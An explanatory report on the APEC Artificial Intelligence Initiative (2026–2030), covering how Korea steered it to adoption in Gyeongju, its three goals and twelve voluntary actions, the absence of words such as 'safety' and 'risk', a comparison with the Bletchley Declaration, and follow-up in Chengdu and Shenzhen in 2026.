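# The APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative (2026–2030)

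## How APEC works and how Korea brought the Initiative to adoption

The APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026–2030) is a short, non-binding text. The leaders of the 21 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum adopted it on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea. It has three goals: wider use of AI across the region, stronger AI skills, and more investment in the data centres, networks and power supply that AI needs. South Korea, which chaired APEC in 2025, proposed the text and steered it to adoption.

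According to Smart City Korea (2025), a government website, the leaders adopted the Initiative and two other documents on the second day of their meeting. One was the Gyeongju Declaration, the general statement that APEC leaders try to issue every year. It covers topics including trade, energy and health, and devotes a paragraph to endorsing the Initiative. The other document was a framework on ageing populations and falling birth rates.

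### A forum of economies that decides by consensus

APEC dates from 1989, and AP (2025) describes its purpose as free and open trade and investment. Andina (2023), Peru's news agency, lists the members: Australia, Brunei Darussalam, Canada, Chile, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Peru, the Philippines, Russia, Singapore, Chinese Taipei, Thailand, the United States and Viet Nam. Together they account for 62% of the world's GDP. APEC calls its participants "member economies" rather than "countries" because Hong Kong is part of China, and Taiwan, which China claims, takes part as Chinese Taipei.

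Each year a different member hosts and chairs APEC and sets its priorities for the year. China followed Korea in 2026, with Viet Nam next in 2027, Mexico in 2028 and Singapore in 2030. The Gyeongju Declaration lists no host for 2029, the fourth of the Initiative's five years.

Officials do most of the work before the leaders meet. The central body is the Senior Officials' Meeting, which holds four formal sessions and one informal session a year and reports to ministers and leaders. Two of the specialised groups under it, the Digital Economy Steering Group (DESG) and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group (TELWG), handle digital matters.

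All of these bodies decide by consensus, so in practice any member can keep a sentence out of a text. When members cannot agree, the existing arrangements continue. According to the delegation report by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2025), Australia, one of the TELWG's co-chairs, proposed at the group's July and August 2025 session that its sub-groups be folded into the plenary to save time. Russia replied that this would require too large a rewrite of the group's mandate to finish by the October deadline. The delegates left the question open, on the understanding that the old structure would continue if they never agreed. A few days earlier, two vice-chairs had taken turns presiding over a meeting of the DESG's sub-group on data privacy because the members had not agreed on a chair.

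When APEC members cannot reach consensus on a matter, the chair can record it in a separate statement. At a ministerial meeting in August 2025, some delegations raised the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and others replied that APEC was no place to settle security questions. The ministers' joint statement did not mention either war, but Korea recorded the exchange in a chair's statement (APEC, 2025), where it also called consensus the forum's "most important tool".

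Agreements between APEC members are not treaties. In APEC's 2024 Machu Picchu Declaration, the leaders described the forum as resting on "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles". A treaty creates duties under international law, and parliaments often have to ratify it. An APEC leaders' text goes to no parliament, and a member that ignores it breaks no law and faces no penalty. This makes agreement much easier, because governments that would never sign a binding agreement on AI with one another can accept a common statement of intent.

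### Digital policy and AI before 2025

The APEC Internet and Digital Economy Roadmap (AIDER) was a predecessor of sorts to the Initiative. APEC (2017) called it a "living document" for advising working groups on where to cooperate. It has eleven focus areas, beginning with digital infrastructure, interoperability and universal broadband. According to APEC's *Digital Economy Steering Group* page, senior officials agreed in 2018 to create the DESG, which reports to them on the roadmap every year.

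AIDER falls under two broader documents, the Putrajaya Vision 2040 and the Aotearoa Plan of Action. The leaders adopted the vision in 2020 as a twenty-year statement of purpose for an "open, dynamic, resilient and peaceful" region, and the plan sets out how to carry it out. In the Initiative, the leaders presented their AI goals as consistent with all three documents. This is standard APEC practice, but here it meant officials could fit the new text into existing programmes without creating a new body.

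The leaders had written very little about AI. In the 2023 Golden Gate Declaration, issued when the United States hosted APEC, they welcomed further international discussion of "governance for digital technology" but did not mention AI. A year later, in Lima, they wrote one sentence about AI, recognising its potential for innovation, sustainable growth and daily life but setting out no action.

APEC's leaders had mentioned AI in November 2024 but had not given it a document of its own. Ambassador Yoon Seong-mee, the Korean diplomat who chaired the senior officials in 2025, therefore overstated when she said at a news conference that March that AI had "never been addressed" at APEC. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea to host APEC summit with focus on AI* (2025) quotes her remark.

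### From a Korean proposal to a shared text

Korea put AI on the agenda at the first senior officials' meeting of its host year, held in Gyeongju from 24 February to 9 March 2025. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *First Senior Officials' Meeting of APEC 2025 Successfully Held in Gyeongju* (2025), named AI cooperation and demographic change as the two "key deliverables", meaning the results Korea wanted leaders to adopt. At this stage the AI proposal was for "guiding principles". Korean officials also met separately with eleven delegations, including those of the United States, China and Russia, and the ministry reported strong support from all of them. Because this is the host's account of diplomatic meetings, it is weak evidence of how far the other delegations agreed on the content.

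Korea was in a political crisis at the time. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law in December 2024, and the National Assembly had impeached him. At the March news conference, a reporter asked whether the crisis threatened the summit, and Eduardo Pedrosa, executive director of the APEC Secretariat, replied that APEC's work had continued through similar situations. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April. Lee Jae Myung won the election on 3 June and took office the next day.

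The new Lee government inherited an AI proposal that already had its name and structure. On 14 May, after the second senior officials' meeting in Jeju, APEC (2025) described a "proposed APEC AI Initiative" made up of a shared outlook, capacity building and investment in AI infrastructure, which are recognisably the three goals of the final text.

It is harder to identify what his government added. After the summit the presidential office said that the Initiative reflected core Korean AI policies. Its two examples, as reported by The Asia Business Daily, were a "Basic AI Society" and an Asia-Pacific AI Center. The text that APEC published includes the centre as something Korea will fund and run by itself. It doesn't use the phrase "Basic AI Society", and the closest passage is about "a society where everyone benefits from technological advancements".

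The next stage was three weeks of meetings in Incheon in late July and August. At the DESG's session, the APEC Business Advisory Council (ABAC), the private-sector body that advises the leaders, presented a voluntary declaration on sustainable AI infrastructure. It warned that the energy use of AI data centres could quadruple by 2030, according to the delegation report of Taiwan's National Development Council (2025). In the Initiative's section on investment, the leaders later took note of ABAC's work. AIDER's work programme was due to expire at the end of the year. China had volunteered to lead the drafting of the next one, but unexpectedly gave up the role and suggested that the Secretariat take over. The Secretariat declined, and the Taiwanese delegation offered to do it.

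On 29 July the DESG and TELWG met jointly, with the Initiative first on their agenda as the main result of Korea's host year. Officials spent 2 August on a draft ministerial statement, which ministers issued on 4 August at what APEC called its first Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting. The Taiwanese report also counts it as the eleventh in an older series of telecommunications ministerials. All 21 members attended, while only 15 had sent delegations to the TELWG session. Japan had objected that the telecommunications group was running the event without the DESG. Korea replied that its science and ICT ministry was in charge of AI and had made the decision.

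The ministers' statement (APEC, 2025) is mostly about digital technology in general. Only one sentence, near the end, is about the Initiative. In it, the ministers commended the work done "under the leadership of Korea" and said they expected the Initiative by the end of the year. Several of the statement's phrases also appear in the Initiative nearly unchanged. Both texts recommend upgrading digital infrastructure in an energy- and resource-efficient way, and both call for "human-centered" policies on work and education. The overlap is consistent with an earlier announcement that the meeting's outcomes would feed into the Initiative (APEC, 2025), but officials were working on both texts in the same months and could have borrowed wording in either direction.

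The ministers named safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability as the keys to benefiting from digitalisation. When the leaders wrote a similar list for AI in November, they left out safety and kept the other four.

The wording changed in another way between May and November. In Jeju, APEC described the proposal as serving "inclusive and sustainable growth" and "sustainable AI infrastructure". In the adopted text, both the growth and the infrastructure are "resilient", "inclusive" is absent, and "sustainable" appears only once. The leaders also left "inclusive" out of the Gyeongju Declaration, after using it repeatedly in Lima the year before. This suggests that one or more members objected to the word in general, and that AI had little to do with it. The official accounts do not name the objectors.

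After the ministerial, South Korea's foreign ministry hosted a dialogue in Incheon on 11 and 12 August for more than 300 officials, business representatives and experts, with speakers from Google, the Korean AI company Upstage and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Foreign Minister Cho Hyun said there that the Initiative was about strategic planning, AI capacity in all sectors, and infrastructure built with private money. In *Responding to Demographic Changes and AI Transformation through Robust Public-Private Collaboration* (2025), the ministry promised further talks with members and companies to get the text adopted. When the third senior officials' meeting closed on 15 August, Yoon Seong-mee spoke of "differences and occasional difficulties" but did not tie them to any document, according to APEC's *Trade, Digital and Sustainability in Focus as Senior Officials Call for Ambition*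 (2025). APEC (2025) still called the Initiative "proposed" on 27 October, five days before adoption, as senior officials began their last session of the year.

The public record of the drafting is thin. Korean and APEC announcements from these months show who proposed the text, when it gained its three parts and which meetings discussed it, but they include no draft and attribute no amendment or objection on AI to any member. Comparing the published wording, as above, is about the only way to tell that the text changed.

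### The last night of talks and the Gyeongju Declaration

The dispute over the Gyeongju Declaration is much better documented, and it was about trade. The Asia Business Daily reported that negotiators worked until 7:30 a.m. on 1 November. Financial News' *'Gyeongju Declaration' Omits Multilateral Free Trade Language* (2025) reports that President Lee told foreign journalists the final text was ready only that morning and that trade and investment had been the main points of contention. The Korea Times' *APEC leaders adopt Gyeongju Declaration for renewed regional cooperation* gives the same cause for the delay.

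The hardest question was whether to mention the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2024 the leaders had supported a rules-based trading system "with the WTO at its core". The Trump administration opposed any such reference in 2025, and the leaders' declaration has none. As a compromise, the foreign and trade ministers acknowledged the WTO's importance in their own joint statement, also released on 1 November. Cho Hyun and Trade Minister Yeo Han-koo had chaired the ministers' meeting on 30 October (APEC, 2025).

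Every specific dispute that the press reported concerned trade, investment or the WTO. According to the presidential office's summary, Korea negotiated overnight on "the texts", in the plural, and mediated between the United States, China, Japan and Russia until all three documents had consensus. That wording could suggest that the AI text was also in dispute. The Initiative may have been finished well before that night, or it may have waited on the rest of the package.

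In the Declaration's main passage on AI, APEC's leaders (2025) endorsed the Initiative as "a joint step" and repeated its opening claim that AI could "fundamentally reshape economies worldwide". They also recognised that AI-enabled procedures could ease trade, and encouraged members to share their experience voluntarily. They credited digital technologies, including AI, with fostering creativity in the cultural industries, and noted AI's "innovative potential" in energy. In the passage on health, which is the most specific, they mentioned early detection, diagnosis and treatment, and called for closer collaboration to widen access to digital health tools. None of these passages contains a deadline or a sum of money.

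Six of the 21 people in the leaders' group photograph on Saturday, 1 November were stand-ins, according to AP's list. Russia sent Deputy Prime Minister Alexei Overchuk, Papua New Guinea its deputy prime minister, Peru and Mexico ministers, and Chinese Taipei an envoy, Lin Hsin-i. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States because President Donald Trump had left South Korea soon after meeting President Xi Jinping of China on 30 October to calm their trade war. The group discussed trade on Friday. On Saturday, with Bessent and Xi present, it discussed AI and adopted the Initiative.

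## The three goals and what the text leaves out

The leaders state three objectives in the second of the Initiative's six numbered paragraphs. First, they want resilient growth through AI innovation and "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems for all". Second, they want every member to take a meaningful part in the changes AI brings, through cooperation and training. Third, they want to encourage AI development and adoption "by leveraging energy and efficient technologies" and by investing in infrastructure. The phrase about energy is odd, but it appears in both the official document and on APEC's web page, so it is probably not an error in one copy. Someone may have deleted an adjective before "energy" or split "energy-efficient" during editing.

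In the fourth paragraph, the leaders turn these objectives into three goals, with twelve actions under them. Each action begins with a bare verb such as "encourage", "share" or "support". The leaders introduce the list with "we will work towards", so the work falls to the 21 governments. They don't assign any action to a particular ministry or APEC group, or set a date for any of them.

### Goal A: AI transformation

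The leaders first encourage each member to review its own readiness for AI and the effects AI is having, so that it can choose priorities to suit its stage of development. The reviews are voluntary. The leaders name no method or reviewer and don't ask members to publish the results, so it could be impossible to compare one member's review with another's. Ready-made measures exist, such as the AI Preparedness Index, which the Asian Development Bank (ADB) used to compare economies in April 2026, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines, developing Asia-Pacific lag in AI readiness* (2026).

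The second action, on collaboration, is for APEC's working groups and "all stakeholders", a phrase that normally includes companies, universities and civic groups. The leaders want them to exchange views, explore cross-border partnerships between governments and companies, and do joint research "where appropriate".

Under policy exchange, members are to share their AI policies and practices voluntarily and compare results. Such exchanges are routine in APEC and were already under way. At the Digital Economy Steering Group's session in July 2025, Japan described a scheme that lets companies planning a new kind of business ask officials beforehand how existing rules apply. Singapore presented a "sandbox", a controlled setting for testing generative AI, as Taiwan's National Development Council reported.

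The last action under this goal, "Secure and Reliable Adoption", is for governments to "continue efforts" on security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability. It is the one action mainly about whether people can depend on AI. The leaders mention only workforce, education and training policies as ways to carry it out, and they don't ask anyone to test an AI system before releasing it.

### Goal B: Skills

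Governments are to develop AI tools for public services and train their staff to use them. To help businesses, they are to share what has worked in particular sectors and support tailored courses, including courses for small firms and startups.

For workers, the leaders encourage lifelong learning and ask members to share information on effective retraining programmes. They say these efforts should help workers "navigate the AI transition, including access to opportunities in the labor market". This is their closest reference to the possibility that people will lose their jobs to AI.

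For the general public, governments are to support basic digital literacy, wider access to AI and awareness of its "responsible use", which the leaders expect to strengthen consumer confidence. The word "responsible" appears nowhere else in the text. The leaders therefore want only AI's users to behave responsibly, and place no matching duty on the companies that build it.

Under the final action, members are to pool expertise, look for partnerships and encourage projects that use local knowledge, culture and languages. Here the leaders also acknowledge Korea's plan for an Asia-Pacific AI Center and "similar initiatives" elsewhere.

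### Goal C: Data centres, power and grids

The third goal is the most concrete. The leaders write that AI needs "significant investment" in cloud computing, data centres, power sources and grids. This is also the only goal under which they write that "APEC economies should" do something, which is to try harder to create good conditions for investors.

Governments are to "take appropriate measures" to upgrade digital infrastructure in a way that uses energy and resources efficiently. This is the most direct instruction to governments in the twelve actions. Companies are to promote investment voluntarily and use AI to run energy systems better, for instance by forecasting and managing demand. Governments are also to bring officials, businesses and others together to discuss how to expand investment, including through public-private partnerships.

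The initiative pays attention to electricity because data centres may not get enough of it. According to *The Data Center Dilemma* (2025), which the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote for ABAC, a single large AI cluster needs as much power as Vancouver or Kuala Lumpur. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in some APEC economies, and lack of power threatens to delay one in five planned data centres worldwide.

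The Initiative doesn't specify which fuels should supply this power. The Gyeongju Declaration, issued the same day, acknowledges an "important role" for natural gas but only notes "discussions" on renewable energy (APEC, 2025). In its summary of the ABAC report, *Powering the Digital Economy*, APF Canada expects fossil fuels to provide about two-thirds of the additional electricity generated for the region's data centres by 2035.

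ABAC wanted governments to forecast data centre demand against energy supply, adopt global sustainability standards and set "ambitious, measurable targets" for green data centres. The Initiative contains no such targets. ABAC published its report in October 2025, probably too late to change the text, but the leaders could have set targets without it.

### "For all" in an unequal region

The leaders repeatedly use the phrase "for all" without defining it, so readers have to infer its meaning from the actions. Small firms get training and introductions to possible partners, but no money. People "facing barriers to accessing AI" are to take part in the AI economy, but the leaders don't say who these people are or what barriers they face. Officials had been more specific in Incheon, where they held a workshop on digital services for older people and Indonesia proposed a project to help women-run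 small businesses use AI.

The sentence on local languages matters because a model that works well in English may work badly in Thai or Indonesian. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Singapore is leading work in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations on test data in several languages, which developers could use to check the quality and safety of a model's answers. The leaders' wording would cover a project like this, but it doesn't commit anyone to starting one.

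The phrase also applies to whole economies. In *From Trade Gains to AI Dividends*, Hernando, Vasquez and Kuriyama (2025) of the Policy Support Unit, APEC's research arm, reported that the average APEC member scores above the world average on AI readiness. They cited estimates that AI adoption could raise GDP by 1.3 to 3.9 percent. They also warned that digital capacity is uneven and that skills gaps are holding back adoption.

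Infrastructure is spread unevenly across APEC. Some APEC markets have 100,000 times more data servers than others, according to ABAC. If that figure compares totals, part of the gap is due to size, since APEC includes both China and Brunei. APF Canada found that the United States and China together hold about 70% of the world's data centre capacity, which leaves about 30% for the other 19 members and everyone outside APEC.

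Members' own reports in Incheon showed the same gap. Korea planned to secure 18,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, by the end of 2026. Indonesia reported that 86% of its schools had no fixed broadband and that three-quarters of its public health centres lacked an adequate connection.

The difference in skills looks smaller, at least on the index the ADB used. TechNode Global reported that developing economies in Asia and the Pacific averaged 0.13 for human capital and labour-market readiness, against 0.17 for advanced ones. All six advanced economies (Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea) belong to APEC, but the developing group includes India and Myanmar, which are not members, so the comparison is only a rough guide to APEC.

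Courses and exchanges of experience can help build skills at modest cost. Servers, cables and power lines need a great deal of capital, and the leaders rely heavily on private investors to provide it. They hope this investment will "bridge digital divides", but investors have reason to prefer places that already have reliable power and many customers. The Initiative contains no fund or guarantee to draw them elsewhere.

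### The missing words

The words "safety", "risk", "governance", "regulation" and "inclusive" do not appear in the official text. "Standards" appears once, in the phrase "living standards". The leaders set no spending figure, numerical target or technical standard, and no rules for the most advanced models. They also leave out privacy, copyright and cross-border data flows, although they promised in the Gyeongju Declaration to keep cooperating on data flows. The closest they come to mentioning the dangers of AI is a promise to address "challenges in the rapidly evolving digital landscape".

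"Secure" and "reliable" express only part of what "safe" means. In AI policy, security usually means protection against attackers, such as hackers who steal data or tamper with a model. Safety also covers harm that a system causes without an attacker, by malfunctioning or by pursuing something its developers did not intend. A model that is secure and reliable in everyday use can still be unsafe, for example if it helps someone make a weapon.

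APEC members had already discussed the missing subjects. In a policy brief from April 2025, APEC (2025) described how members were managing the risks of AI and hoped for "inclusive, transparent, and innovation-friendly AI ecosystems". The leaders' text also mentions AI ecosystems but uses different adjectives. According to Taiwan's National Development Council, the Policy Support Unit warned officials in July about misuse and opaque algorithms, and recommended common governance principles and a certification scheme. At the same session, China stressed development, safety and governance equally, the United States presented its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for organisations, and ABAC called for risk-based regulation.

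Korea had passed a law, due to take effect in 2026, with rules for high-risk and generative AI. ABAC's business advisers asked for "responsible, safe" AI in their *Report to APEC Economic Leaders*. On the day the Initiative was adopted, President Lee spoke of technology that "fosters inclusive growth", as quoted in Manila Bulletin's *APEC leaders launch 'AI for All' vision, adopt Gyeongju Declaration* (2025). This language was common enough that its absence from the text was probably not accidental.

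### A comparison with the Bletchley Declaration

Two years earlier, the United States and China had both accepted a text that used all five of the missing words, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It came out of a summit in Britain in November 2023. The original participants were 28 countries and the European Union. Ten of the countries were APEC members, and an eleventh member, New Zealand, joined in October 2024.

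| Word | APEC Initiative | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| safety | 0 | 12 |
| risk | 0 | 18 |
| inclusive | 0 | 6 |
| governance | 0 | 1 |
| regulation | 0 | 1 |
| infrastructure | 11 | 0 |
| resilient | 9 | 0 |

The counts leave out the documents' titles, and "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based".

Participants at Bletchley focused on "frontier" AI, mainly meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time. They feared that people might misuse these models or lose control of them, and that this could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Initiative uses the word "frontiers" only in the phrase "new frontiers for innovation", and it does not distinguish advanced models from other AI products.

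The two texts also set out different expectations for companies. At Bletchley, governments said developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and called on them to test and evaluate their systems. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. In Gyeongju, the leaders asked companies to invest and to make energy systems more efficient.

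The Bletchley Declaration was hardly stricter in form than the APEC initiative. It set no numerical targets or penalties, and it allowed for "national circumstances" and different approaches among countries. It also covered AI's benefits and the needs of developing countries at some length. So a voluntary text can discuss AI's risks and still be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing.

The comparison has limits, though. Britain called its summit to discuss AI safety, while APEC exists to promote trade and growth. Ten APEC members, including Russia, Malaysia and Viet Nam, are not on the Bletchley list. The Biden administration accepted the Bletchley text, but the Trump administration was in office by the time APEC met in Gyeongju.

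### Possible reasons for the omissions

No participant appears to have explained the omissions publicly, so this explanation is inference. The best clue is the Initiative's third paragraph, in which the leaders acknowledge "different approaches to their respective AI policies" and promise to complement the work of specialised international organisations. The Policy Support Unit had sorted members into those with dedicated AI laws, those actively considering them, and those relying on existing law and voluntary guidance. A sentence on regulation would have had to suit all three groups. Omitting regulation was easier, and the leaders could reasonably say that other bodies were dealing with it.

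Several months before APEC adopted the Initiative, *Beyond western paradigms* (2025), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, described the forum's approach to AI as distinctly practical and contrasted it with Western debates about universal regulation. It also called this approach a "governance model" that combined principles with operational standards, but the Initiative contains very little of either.

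Objections to particular words may also have played a part, as they probably did with "inclusive". The omission of "safety" is harder to explain this way, because ministers had accepted the word in August. Somebody presumably wanted it out, but the record doesn't show who. It may have been the United States, which had disputes over wording that autumn. American officials had been willing to present a framework with "risk" in its title in July, but that doesn't rule the United States out, because presenting a voluntary domestic guide is easier than signing a leaders' text.

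The Initiative's wording has not changed since November 2025, but other APEC work has addressed some of what it leaves out. In a July 2026 statement from an AI forum, APEC members encouraged "innovation that addresses risks" and promised to work on cross-border data flows. Ministers also took up privacy and children's online safety that year, according to CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI*. Members could evidently agree on some of this language below the level of leaders and with China as chair.

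## How a voluntary text is carried out, and what was done in 2026

A government can follow almost all of the Initiative without changing what it does. APEC's commitments are voluntary, and the leaders also chose wording that requires very little.

### Verbs that ask for little

The twelve actions in APEC's official text run to 23 sentences. Eight of them begin with "encourage", and "promote", "facilitate" and "support" begin two each. Most of these verbs are easy to satisfy:

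| Verbs | Example from the Initiative | What a government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| encourage, promote, support | Lifelong learning | Speak in favour of it, or help someone who is already doing it |
| explore, facilitate, share | Cross-border partnerships with companies | Hold a discussion, attend one or send in a document |
| acknowledge, recognize, note | Korea's planned AI centre | Nothing more |
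| continue, take appropriate measures | Upgrades to digital infrastructure | Act, in whatever way it thinks appropriate |

The word "voluntary" appears four times in the Initiative: twice in the action on AI readiness reviews (in its heading and its text), once about governments exchanging policies, and once about companies' efforts to promote investment. The word has no legal effect, since nothing else in the Initiative is compulsory either. It probably reassured members who feared that a review would turn into a ranking, or that sharing a policy would open it to criticism.

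A government accused of doing too little could also quote either of two other passages in its defence. In the third paragraph, the leaders acknowledge members' "different approaches" to AI policy, which covers what a government decides to do about AI. In the last paragraph, they promise to respect "flexible implementation approaches", which covers how a government carries out the Initiative.

"Will" also appears four times. The leaders "will work towards" the goals, Korea will pay for and run its AI centre, officials will review progress every year, and the DESG, one of APEC's two digital groups, will include the results in a report. The members' firmest joint promises are therefore to review progress and report on it.

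This could still have some effect. An official who has to describe her government's AI work to 20 other delegations every summer has a reason to want work to report, and she can cite a leaders' text when she asks her finance ministry for money. The effect depends on how seriously officials take the yearly review.

### The review chain

The leaders set out the procedure in the fifth paragraph. They encourage APEC's working groups to add AI to their own plans "where appropriate". The groups are then to tell the DESG and its telecommunications counterpart, the TELWG, what they have done. The DESG and TELWG review progress at their annual joint meeting. After consulting the TELWG and other groups, the DESG covers the Initiative in its annual AIDER report to the Concluding Senior Officials' Meeting (CSOM), the officials' last session of the year. A final review follows in 2030.

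Suppose Peru decides to review its readiness for AI in early 2027. Its officials choose the questions and the method. They find that few civil servants know how to use AI tools, so they make training a priority. Peru's delegate can present the findings at the joint meeting of the DESG and TELWG that year, but doesn't have to, because the leaders wrote only that the meeting "should" include information on what members are doing. If the delegate does present them, the DESG might include a sentence or two about Peru in its AIDER report.

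Senior officials receive that report at the CSOM, but the leaders did not tell them what to do with it. In 2025 the CSOM opened only five days before the leaders adopted their texts, which left little time for a report to influence those texts. Peru's review may come up again in 2030.

If Peru never carries out a review, it misses no deadline, because none exists, and no official is responsible for asking why. The only visible result is that the DESG's report lacks a sentence about Peru. The DESG could publish a list of members that had completed reviews, which would show who had not, but the group works by consensus, so Peru could object to the list.

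The leaders also don't say who will write the final review, what the writers should measure or whether APEC will publish it. They recorded no starting point in 2025. AI adoption across the region will almost certainly have risen by 2030, so a report that it has risen would be little evidence of what the Initiative achieved.

The first yearly review was due in 2026, and it is unclear whether it took place. APEC held its main digital meetings of the year in Chengdu, China, in July. The ministers who met there praised the work of the DESG and TELWG but did not mention a progress review, and neither did the participants in an AI forum the next day. That is only weak evidence that there was no review, because the two groups do much of their business in sessions that get no public statement, and many of the details about their 2025 meetings come from Taiwanese delegates' reports. If the groups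 did skip the review, APEC failed in the first year to keep one of the Initiative's few definite promises.

### The Asia-Pacific AI Center

The Asia-Pacific AI Center is the most tangible part of the Initiative, but the other members only "acknowledge Korea's decision" to establish it, and they describe it as "self-funded and independently operated by Korea". They do not found it, endorse it or promise to use it. Korea can therefore open the Center without APEC's approval, but it can't count on the other members for money or staff.

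The leaders give the Center the broad tasks of AI training, innovation and information sharing in the region. They don't say how many people it should train, or whether it should offer computing power or do research. They also leave out its cost, location and opening date.

Korean cities soon began to compete for it. On 17 November 2025, sixteen days after the leaders adopted the Initiative, the mayor of Pohang, a steel-making city near Gyeongju, met the heads of research institutions to plan a bid. The city said it already hosted international institutes, including the Asia Pacific Center for Theoretical Physics, The Asia Business Daily reported. Pohang formally announced its bid at a ceremony at city hall on 22 December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Korea's Leading Industrial City to the Hub of Asia-Pacific AI Cooperation*.

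Gyeongju's mayor, Joo Nak-young, was still arguing for the Center the following summer. In his opinion article *APEC's Success Must Now Lead to the Asia-Pacific AI Center*, Joo (2026) wrote that what an international event leaves behind matters more than the event itself, and that the Center should be at the heart of the summit's legacy. He also called it the "APEC AI Center", although it will not belong to APEC.

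Korea has a second project with a very similar name. Park (2026), in *From 'Global' to 'Asia-Pacific AI Hub'*, reported that the government had conceived an Asia-Pacific AI Hub, a special district for AI companies, around the Gyeongju summit and was drawing up a master plan. The government was considering lifting regulations there so that companies could test AI in fields such as medicine and robotics, giving them priority access to state-owned chips and data, and letting foreign AI specialists in without visas. It planned to spend 10.5 billion won in 2026 and continue its support until 2030. Pohang and Ulsan had already said they would compete to host the hub.

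The 10.5 billion won cannot be assumed to be the Center's budget, because Park does not say that the hub and the Center are one project, and their purposes differ. The hub is meant to attract companies and talent to Korea, while the Center is meant to train people and share information across the region. Korea may eventually put them in the same place or combine them.

*Science Ministry to Put 9.4 Trillion Won into AI Next Year* (Seo, 2026), which covers the ministry's proposed budget for 2027, does not mention the Center either. It does mention a "Global AI Hub", but this is a third project, to be set up with international organisations to work on problems such as climate and food. The Center's money could be in a smaller budget line or come from another ministry.

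At the next APEC summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Lee Jae Myung said the Center was still being established and would draw on members' expertise to support cooperation and innovation (Yi, 2026, *Lee urges APEC leaders to back renewed talks with North Korea*). The Korean headline of Choi's (2026) *President Lee: Asia-Pacific AI Center Under Way Will Be a Focal Point for Cooperation* uses a phrase that can simply mean that the government is pursuing the project. Korea does not appear to have announced a site, a budget or an opening date by then. Although a year is a short time to set up an international centre, the Initiative runs for only five years.

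### Ministers and experts in Chengdu

As host, China kept AI on the agenda. Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, chaired a meeting of digital and AI ministers in Chengdu on 23 July. In APEC's *2026 Digital and AI Ministerial Statement*, the ministers named the Initiative as one of the documents guiding their work and repeated the clause about members' "different approaches". They also agreed to continue the ministerial, which Korea started, in Viet Nam in 2027.

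On the following day China hosted the APEC High-Level Forum on AI. The resulting text, APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), also cites the Initiative and sets out four priority areas:

- **Secure development and deployment.** Members are to exchange advice on building reliable AI infrastructure and work to ease the flow of data across borders.
- **Responsible adoption.** This covers education and training, and the use of AI in trade and customs.
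- **An enabling environment for innovation.** Members commend "market-oriented" policies and encourage support for open-source models, which developers release for others to use and modify.
- **Broad-based cooperation.** Members welcome training and the sharing of knowledge, so that all of them can take part in the AI economy.

Much of this overlaps with the Initiative's goals. The main additions are open-source AI and the passages on data and risk. The members also committed to holding policy dialogues on AI during the DESG's plenary meetings. This is a modest step, but it gives AI a regular place on the group's agenda, which the Initiative had done only through the yearly review.

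Both Chengdu texts contain warnings that the leaders had left out in Gyeongju. The ministers listed data breaches, online scams and "the deliberate misuse of AI" as risks. They expressed "deep concern" about scams, the strongest language in their statement, and asked industry to improve its accountability. They also wrote of the "responsible development" of AI, applying the word "responsible" to developers, while the leaders had applied it only to users.

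This is still very different from the Bletchley Declaration. The dangers the ministers named come from criminals and other malicious users. They did not discuss models that malfunction or escape their developers' control, and they did not ask companies to test advanced models before release. The closest they came to requesting tests was a passage, almost identical in both Chengdu texts, that encourages support for open-source projects with "strong security assurance". They used the word "safe" to describe the "digital environment" as a whole.

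Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened the forum by calling for open, safe and people-centred AI development. Participants asked AI developers to be more transparent and called for governance approaches that work across borders, according to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026). The forum's statement reflected these calls only in its general promise to address risks.

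The APEC Secretariat writes more freely in its press releases than members do in the texts they negotiate, so anyone who relies on the releases will get an exaggerated idea of what the members agreed. In APEC's (2026) announcement of the forum statement, the Secretariat said participants had discussed AI that is "secure, responsible and inclusive". The statement does not contain the word "inclusive", and its fourth priority is "broad-based" cooperation, which looks like a substitute. APEC's release on the ministers' meeting refers to "approaches to AI governance", but the word "governance" does not appear in the ministers' statement.

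### The leaders in Shenzhen

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November and adopted two documents that cite the Initiative. APEC's *2026 Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* is their general statement for the year, and APEC's *Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026) is about jobs.

The leaders hardly used the term "AI". In the statement on jobs and the Outlook's section on innovation, it appears only in the Initiative's name. Otherwise they wrote "digital and emerging technologies", even where this made for awkward English. In Gyeongju they had promised to take account of people's varying levels of "foundational AI knowledge". The statement on jobs repeats this passage with "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" instead. The Initiative's heading "Building AI Capacities at All Levels" reappears as a promise to build "digital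 and emerging technologies capabilities at all levels". In July ministers had warned about the misuse of "AI and other emerging technologies", but the leaders' warning in November referred to "digital and emerging technologies".

The drafters most likely started from wording about AI and replaced the term throughout. One or more members may not have wanted a second leaders' text on AI so soon after the first, or the drafters may have wanted to cover robotics and other technologies as well. The leaders did not explain the change. It leaves the Initiative as the only document that APEC's leaders have devoted to AI.

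In the Outlook, they also described the Initiative rather modestly, commending it as part of APEC's efforts "to advance discussions" on technology, without reporting any results or asking for faster progress.

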